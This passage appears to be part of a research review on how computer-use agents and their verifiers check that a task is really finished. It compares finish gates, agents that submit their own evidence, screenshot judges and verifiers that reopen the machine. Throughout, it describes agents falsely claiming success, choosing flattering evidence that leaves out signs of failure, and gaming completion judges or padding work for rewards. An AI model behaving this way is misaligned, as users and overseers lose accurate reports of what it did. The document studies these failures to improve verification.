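Of the 105 tasks that reached the gate, 28% were fully correct, compared with 29% of the 96 it accepted. The gate's final approval therefore provides almost no information about whether a task is fully correct.

The main reason is that many of the remaining faults were wrong values in the right place. Yang and colleagues attribute 38 of the 79 imperfect results to reasoning errors, such as a wrong value or a misread instruction. A gate that interprets the same source in the same way as the agent will accept the same mistake, much as a test can be based on the same misreading of a bug report as the patch it checks. By the researchers' count, a check for missing, unsaved or misplaced work could have caught only 14 of the 68 wrong acceptances.

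The table understates the gate's usefulness because it records only the last verdict, so a task that the agent repaired after a rejection appears as accepted. The gate sent 28 tasks back at least once, and 6 of them ended fully correct. The gate can also catch some wrong values. In one of those 6 tasks, it derived the status of 40 sales leads from the original records and found that the agent had taken one status from an outdated record.

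Without the gate, the share of fully correct tasks fell from 26.9% to 23.1%, a difference of four tasks out of 108, and the average score with partial credit fell from 61.6% to 57.5%. Making the main agent work through the screen lowered the average score more, to 51.3%. The gate appears to help mainly by prompting repairs, although a four-task difference is weak evidence.

Before seeing the attempt, the checker in *SCOUT* (2026) lists what the user asked for, where each result should appear, and how to check for it. This keeps the attempt from influencing the list, but the list can still be wrong if the checker misreads the instruction.

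### When the agent cannot read the stored state

Direct inspection is not always possible. An airline will not let a customer's agent query its reservation database. A company may allow an agent to use an application but not a terminal, as Zhou and colleagues did with their screen-only agents. Some applications have no convenient way to read or change their data through code. When Yang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 only a command line, without StateAct's other parts, it averaged 45.9%, compared with 54.8% when it worked from screenshots.

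Even with full access, an agent may look in the wrong place. In *GUI vs. CLI*, a command-line agent had to change Audacity's default sample format. It set a plausible entry called `DefaultProjectSampleFormatChoice`, but Audacity keeps the setting under `Quality/DefaultSampleFormat`, which had not changed. Reading back the entry it had set would have confirmed the edit without showing that it had any effect. An agent can also look too early. Some programs write their settings to disk only when they close, so an agent that reads the file before then could reject correct work.

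When only the screen is available, the agent can check the result by a different route from the one it used to make the change. After booking a flight, it can open the list of reservations instead of relying on the confirmation page. It can also close and reopen a settings window, or reload the page. These checks still use screenshots, but they make the application fetch its stored data again, so the agent is more likely to notice if a change wasn't saved. *Task-State Governance* (2026) builds a similar rule into its scaffold, which keeps a task open until a separate verifier has checked new evidence from the screen.

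*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a verifier that starts with the last screenshot, moves to earlier ones if necessary, and inspects files or settings only if the images are inconclusive. This order saves work, but it depends on the verifier correctly detecting when an image is not enough. In the spreadsheet task, a clear screenshot of 1,240 in B7 could end the check before the verifier reads the file.

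### When a check changes the result

Checking can also damage finished work. Opening an unread email usually marks it as read, which matters if the user wanted it left unread. An agent that is unsure whether an order went through may press Submit again and place a second one. In one Excel run in *Are We There Yet?*, the agent created the required new sheet, did not recognise that it was finished, and kept using the same control, which added more sheets.

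The spreadsheet script has a similar risk. It only reads the file, but if it saved the workbook after loading it with `data_only=True`, it would replace every formula with its last stored result, and the total would still look right on screen. Changing B2 in the original file to see whether the total updates is also risky, because the agent might save the test value.

Scaffolds try to prevent such damage with instructions or restrictions. *VeriCUA* (2026) uses an agent to inspect finished desktop tasks and tells it "to observe and verify, not to change the state". That agent can still click, type and press keys, so the rule works only if the agent follows it. StateAct sets a stronger restriction by blocking its gate from using the file editor, but an ordinary shell command can still overwrite a file unless the system's permissions prevent it.

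The safest way to check a file is to run any test that changes something on a copy, then read the original without saving it. A snapshot of the whole machine can protect an application's settings in the same way. Neither a copy nor a snapshot can undo actions outside the machine, such as a second flight booking, so the agent should check those actions by looking at existing records and never repeat them as a test.

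## Training computer-use agents to gather evidence of success

StateAct's finish gate checks an agent's work from outside, so the agent doesn't have to learn to check anything itself. *SmartSnap* (Cai, Qin and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a phone-operating agent to prove that it has finished. The agent picks a few moments from its own session, and a judge that sees only those moments decides whether the task is complete. The agent is well placed to collect this proof because it still has the app open.

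### From a finished task to a submitted proof

Suppose a user asks the agent to record a $12 lunch in an expense app.

1. The agent works through the app. The scaffold numbers each action and stores it with the screen that followed.
2. When the agent thinks it has finished, it looks back for the pairs of action and screen that prove it.
3. If the proof is missing, the agent takes further actions to get it. The form may simply close after the agent taps Save, for example, so the agent opens the list of transactions.
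4. The agent submits a short message and the numbers of one to three pairs.
5. Software copies those pairs from the record and sends them to the judge, along with the task and the message.
6. The judge decides whether the pairs are relevant, and then whether they prove that the task is complete.

Cai and colleagues illustrate the third step with a browser extension. When the agent clicks "Add extension", a confirmation window closes, but the browser may not have loaded the extension. The agent can check by looking for the new icon in the toolbar.

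In the experiments, the agent and the judge, DeepSeek-R1, read a compressed text description of each screen instead of an image, so the results do not show how well the method works when a model has to interpret screenshots.

### What the reward pays for

An agent earns 0.2 for relevant evidence and another 0.8 if the evidence proves that it completed the task. It loses 1.0 for a badly formatted answer. The judge examines each submission three times and has to find the task complete at least twice. The design also includes a small penalty that grows with the amount of evidence.

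Relevant evidence can show a failure. If the task is to turn off Wi-Fi, a screen with Wi-Fi still on earns the 0.2. This gives the agent something to learn from on tasks it cannot yet do, but it gives the agent no reason to admit that it failed:

| Attempt, with relevant evidence | Reward |
|---|---|
| Task completed, and the judge accepts the proof | 1.0 |
| Task failed, agent claims success, and the judge accepts | 1.0 |
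| Task failed, agent claims success, and the judge rejects | 0.2 |
| Task failed, and the agent admits it | 0.2 |

An agent that falsely claims success never gets less reward than one that admits failure, and it gets more whenever the judge wrongly accepts the claim. The instructions also discourage admitting failure, since they tell the agent never to give up or call a task impossible and tell the judge to fail any attempt whose message admits failure. These rules may keep an agent trying when every task has a solution, but they are a poor way to teach accurate reporting.

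### Whether gathering evidence caused the gains

Cai and colleagues trained their agents on 726 tasks, then tested them on AndroidLab, which has 138 other tasks in nine phone apps. In training, they first fine-tuned each model on examples that included submitting evidence, then applied reinforcement learning with GRPO.

| Model | Prompted | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with evidence | Then reinforcement learning |
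|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 5.07% | 20.28% | 23.91% | 31.15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.32% | 20.28% | 30.15% | 30.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.14% | 19.56% | 26.81% | 36.23% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.12% | 22.46% | 28.98% | 34.78% |

Qwen3-8B completed 14 tasks at first, 37 after fine-tuning with evidence, and 50 after reinforcement learning. The last score matches that of DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model that supplied some of Qwen3-8B's training examples. Another language model, GLM4, graded these final results from the full sessions, so an agent could not raise its score just by selecting its evidence well. But Cai and colleagues did not use AndroidLab's rule-based checks, so the scores still depend on a model's judgment.

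None of the comparisons isolates the effect of gathering evidence. Both kinds of fine-tuning used the same tasks, but the examples with evidence came from DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B-A22B, while those for ordinary fine-tuning came from an older dataset. Better examples could explain some or all of the seven-point difference for Qwen3-8B. Cai and colleagues also did not use reinforcement learning to train a model that doesn't gather evidence. A fair control would start from the same fine-tuned model, make the same number of attempts, and take its reward from a judge that reads the whole session.

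Results from LLaMA3.1-8B hint at what that control might show. Early in reinforcement learning, the model submitted its last few screens as evidence, but later it submitted only the last one. Its success rate still rose by seven points, which suggests that much of the gain did not depend on selecting screens carefully. Cai and colleagues think the model's evidence was limited because it acted without first writing out any reasoning.

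The final screen can be good evidence if the agent has opened the right one. For example, after training, Qwen3-8B turned on a phone's dark theme and submitted only the final screen, which showed the switch on. The published training curves show the number of items of evidence submitted (about 1.5 on average by the end) and the number of turns, which fell for every model. They do not show how often agents took an extra action to obtain proof, so it is unclear how much the agents learned to do this.

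### When the agent chooses flattering evidence

An agent that selects its own evidence can leave out evidence that it failed. In the expense example, it might fill in the form correctly, tap Save, get an error and submit only the screen showing the completed form. Or it might save the lunch expense, open the list of transactions, and then delete the entry by accident. If it submits the earlier screen of the list, the judge sees a genuine screen with the right entry and can't tell that the entry was deleted.

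*SmartSnap* has several safeguards against misleading evidence:

- **A strict judge.** The judge must not assume anything that the evidence does not show, and it must trace each statement to a particular item. It should reject the unsaved form. It would probably accept the deleted entry, because its rule to trust the later of two conflicting screens only helps if the agent submits both.
- **Unaltered records.** The agent submits item numbers, and software copies the contents, so the agent cannot invent a screen. It can still omit one.
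- **A limit on evidence.** With only three items, an agent cannot bury the judge in material. But the limit also gives the agent a legitimate reason to omit things, and three screens may not be enough to prove that it met five requirements.

Requiring two favourable judgments out of three probably adds little protection, because the same model reads the same misleading screen each time and may repeat its mistake.

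Cai and colleagues did not test these safeguards separately or report how often the judge accepted failed attempts. The software could easily also give the judge the final screen and a list of every action taken after the selected evidence. The judge could then see whether the agent had changed anything since then, much as *Knowing When to Stop* requires a check to come after the last edit.

### Judging from the last screenshot alone

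*Are We Done Yet?* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2025) tested the simplest kind of judge, which sees only the task and the final screenshot. Three computer-use agents attempted 1,260 tasks written for 42 built-in macOS apps, and five vision-language models judged whether they had succeeded. The judges' verdicts matched human labels 52% to 73% of the time. Newer models may read screens better than these, which date from 2023 and 2024, but they still couldn't check anything missing from the final screenshot, such as an unsaved file or a setting on another page.

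When the judge decided that a task was incomplete, the agent received its explanation and tried once more from where it had stopped. This raised the agents' success rates by a relative 27% on average, and the weakest agents gained the most. Some of that gain may have come from the second attempt rather than the explanation, because the experiment did not include a retry with a generic message. Sumyk and Kosovan did not train the agents. They were concerned about false completion claims but measured only the judge's accuracy and the share of tasks completed.

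### A verifier that reopens the menu

A judge can gather evidence itself instead of relying on what the agent selects. VAGEN, the verifier in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, can use the machine after the agent has stopped. In one case, a user asked an agent to turn on Ubuntu's "Do Not Disturb" mode. The agent opened the notification panel and clicked the switch, then reported success even though the panel had closed and only the desktop was visible.

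VAGEN first examined the agent's screenshots, which showed the switch off before the click and nothing useful afterwards. It then looked at the live desktop and saw a notification that led it to check further. It opened the wrong menu before finding the notification panel, where the switch was still off. It confirmed this with shell commands and rejected the work.

The agent could have found the same evidence by reopening the panel. An agent trained as in *SmartSnap* would have had a reason to do so, because neither of its screens proved that the switch was on.

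VAGEN used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to verify the same model's work on 361 desktop tasks. The verifier agreed with human labels 92.9% of the time but with the benchmark's test scripts only 83.1% of the time. Much of the difference came from scripts that rejected correct work. One task asked the agent to name a photo after the mountain in it, and the script rejected "Mount Huashan.jpg" because its list of accepted names did not include it. Two researchers reviewed every run that the scripts had failed and agreed that 34 had succeeded.

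The published precision, recall and task counts make it possible to calculate both kinds of error against the human labels. The first two rows are earlier methods, rerun with the same model:

| Method | What it examined | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiRL | Last screenshot | 23% | 27% |
| ZeroGUI | Last 15 screenshots | 25% | 12% |
| VAGEN | Summary of actions, selected screenshots and the live machine | 11% | 5% |

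More screenshots helped the judge recognise successful runs but did not help it catch failures. VAGEN accepted fewer than half as many failed runs as the judge. Access to the machine accounts for part of this improvement, since VAGEN's accuracy against the scripts fell from 83.1% to 78.5% without it. Removing only the ability to operate the screen lowered accuracy to 79.4%, while removing only shell and Python commands lowered it to 82.0%. On these tasks, operating the screen, for example to reopen a menu, was therefore more useful than running commands to read stored data.

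The verifier also provided better training rewards than the other methods tested. The researchers trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B with GRPO on about 6,000 generated tasks, changing only the method used to judge each attempt. The share of OSWorld-Verified tasks completed rose from 22.4% to 34.3% with VAGEN and to 30.5% with ProRe, the next best method. *SmartSnap* lacks this kind of controlled comparison, although the experiment compares ways of judging an agent and does not test whether the agent itself should gather evidence.

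### Learning when to look

Inspecting the machine after every attempt takes a lot of resources. *VeriCUA* trains a small judge to decide what to inspect and when to stop, while a second model with fixed weights carries out the inspections. The choice of what to inspect can determine whether a judge reaches a verdict. In one task that required notes on every slide of a presentation, a single slide without notes was enough to prove failure. The trained judge looked for such a slide, while GPT-5.4 requested a comparison of every slide and never reached a verdict.

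The judge's reward depends on whether its verdict was right and whether it inspected the machine:

| Verdict | Without inspection | After inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| No usable verdict | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Let *c* be the chance that a verdict based on the screenshots is right, and *d* the chance that it is right after an inspection. The average rewards are 1.7*c* − 0.7 and *d* − 0.3, so inspecting earns more only if

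$$d > 1.7c - 0.4$$

When the judge is more than about 82% sure, the penalty for inspecting exceeds the expected gain in reward, even if inspection would settle the question. A developer who cares more about preventing false completion claims than about saving compute should therefore reduce the penalty.

Training a four-billion-parameter judge raised its agreement with the test scripts on 414 OSWorld runs from 73.7% to 82.0%, about the same as GPT-5.4 without training (81.9%). The trained judge did better than GPT-5.4 on phone tasks, at 77.5%, but reached only 62.8% on a set of web tasks. VAGEN's method reached 65.3% on OSWorld when the researchers ran it with the untrained four-billion-parameter model, so its high accuracy seems to depend on a strong model as well as on access to the machine.

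The researchers then used the trained judge to reward an agent, Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking. They measured Pass@4, the share of tasks that an agent completes at least once in four attempts:

| Source of the reward | Pass@4, all 280 tasks |
|---|---|
| None (starting agent) | 43.93% |
| ZeroGUI | 45.36% |
| The same judge before training | 45.71% |
| *VeriCUA*'s trained judge | 47.14% |

The agent went from completing 123 tasks to 132, only four more than with the untrained judge. It had trained on 206 of the 280 tasks. On the other 74, which each involve several applications, it went from completing 13 to 17. The direction of these results is encouraging, but the differences are small enough that repeating the experiment could change the ranking.

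During training, the judge tried to inspect the machine after only 4.3% of attempts, so it based most rewards on the recorded actions and screenshots. Its verdicts disagreed with the test scripts 18.6% of the time. It rejected few successful attempts (4.6%) and rarely failed to reach a verdict, so most of the disagreements must have been attempts that it accepted and the scripts rejected. Some of these may have been correct work, as in VAGEN's evaluation, but in the rest the judge rewarded the agent for tasks it had not completed.

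### Auditing the recording instead

*OS-Themis* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) also aims to reduce false acceptance, but its verifier reads the recorded session without interacting with the machine. One model picks out the steps that matter, such as opening the camera and taking the photo. A second compares the screens before and after each step to see whether it worked. A third looks for gaps, such as a missing check that the final result persisted, and can send the list of steps back for revision. A fourth then decides whether the task succeeded.

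The best version was 88.0% accurate on 1,409 recorded sessions from phones, desktops and the web, compared with 79.6% for ZeroGUI using the same underlying model. The published figures imply that the best version accepted about 6% of failed sessions and rejected 18% of successful ones. Without the model that looks for gaps, it accepted about 15% and rejected 12%. Li and colleagues prefer the stricter version because accepting a failed session reinforces the wrong behaviour, which they argue does more harm than losing some successful sessions. VAGEN's percentages come from different sessions and a different source of labels, so comparing the two doesn't show that auditing a recording works better than inspecting the machine.

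Training with this verifier raised the share of AndroidWorld tasks completed from 45.3% to 51.3% for a four-billion-parameter agent and from 47.6% to 54.7% for an eight-billion-parameter agent. Training with ZeroGUI's rewards raised these shares to only 46.1% and 51.7%. In a larger run with 1,024 training tasks, the smaller agent reached 55.6%.

The verifier also helped select training examples. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the same two agents on all 15,110 sessions they had collected, the agents got worse. Fine-tuning on only the sessions that *OS-Themis* accepted improved them by 6.9 and 5.0 points.

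Li and colleagues warn that an agent may still learn to produce screens that exploit the judge's mistakes. Agents have already padded their work to earn a process reward, and they could game a completion judge in a similar way.

### More completed tasks or fewer false claims

All four training studies measured how many tasks the agent completed:

| Study | Trained agent | Benchmark | Before | After |
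|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SmartSnap* | Qwen3-8B, already fine-tuned | AndroidLab | 26.8% | 36.2% |
| *Agentic Reward Modeling* | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | OSWorld-Verified | 22.4% | 34.3% |
| *VeriCUA* | Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | OSWorld (Pass@4) | 43.9% | 47.1% |
| *OS-Themis* | Qwen3-VL-8B | AndroidWorld | 47.6% | 54.7% |

None of these studies measured how often the trained agent claimed success on a task it had failed, and the completion rate does not measure this. Suppose two agents each complete 50 of AndroidLab's 138 tasks. One claims success on all 138, so 88 of its claims are false. The other claims success on the 50 it completed and on 10 it failed, and reports failure on the remaining 78. Their completion rates are the same, but a user could trust the second agent's reports far more.

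Completing more tasks reduces false claims somewhat. If Qwen3-8B had claimed success on every AndroidLab task, reinforcement learning would have cut its false claims from 101 to 88, but the model would still have claimed success on every task it failed. A better measure is the share of failed runs that end in a completion claim, which RUIBench reports for its robot-controlling agents. Pass@4 is especially unhelpful here because an agent can falsely claim success three times and still get full credit if its fourth attempt succeeds.

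Rewards from external verifiers don't favour accurate reports either. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, *VeriCUA* and *OS-Themis*, an attempt gets a reward of 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 otherwise. An agent that fails and reports the failure therefore gets 0, the same as an agent that falsely claims success and is rejected by the verifier.

A developer could change this by paying for accurate reports of failure. Suppose a completed task earns 1, an admission of failure with supporting evidence earns 0.2, and a false claim costs 0.5. If the agent thinks it has a probability *p* of having succeeded, claiming success earns more on average when

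$$p - 0.5(1-p) > 0.2$$

or when *p* is above about 47%. Below that, the agent does better to admit failure, or to look for more evidence first. The figures assume that the judge can tell the cases apart.

Such a reward could also teach the agent to give up. If every attempt in a GRPO group fails and the agent admits failure in only one, that attempt gets the highest advantage in the group, even if the agent quit after one tap. The developer would have to track completed tasks and false claims separately during training to see whether false claims were falling just because the agent was attempting less.
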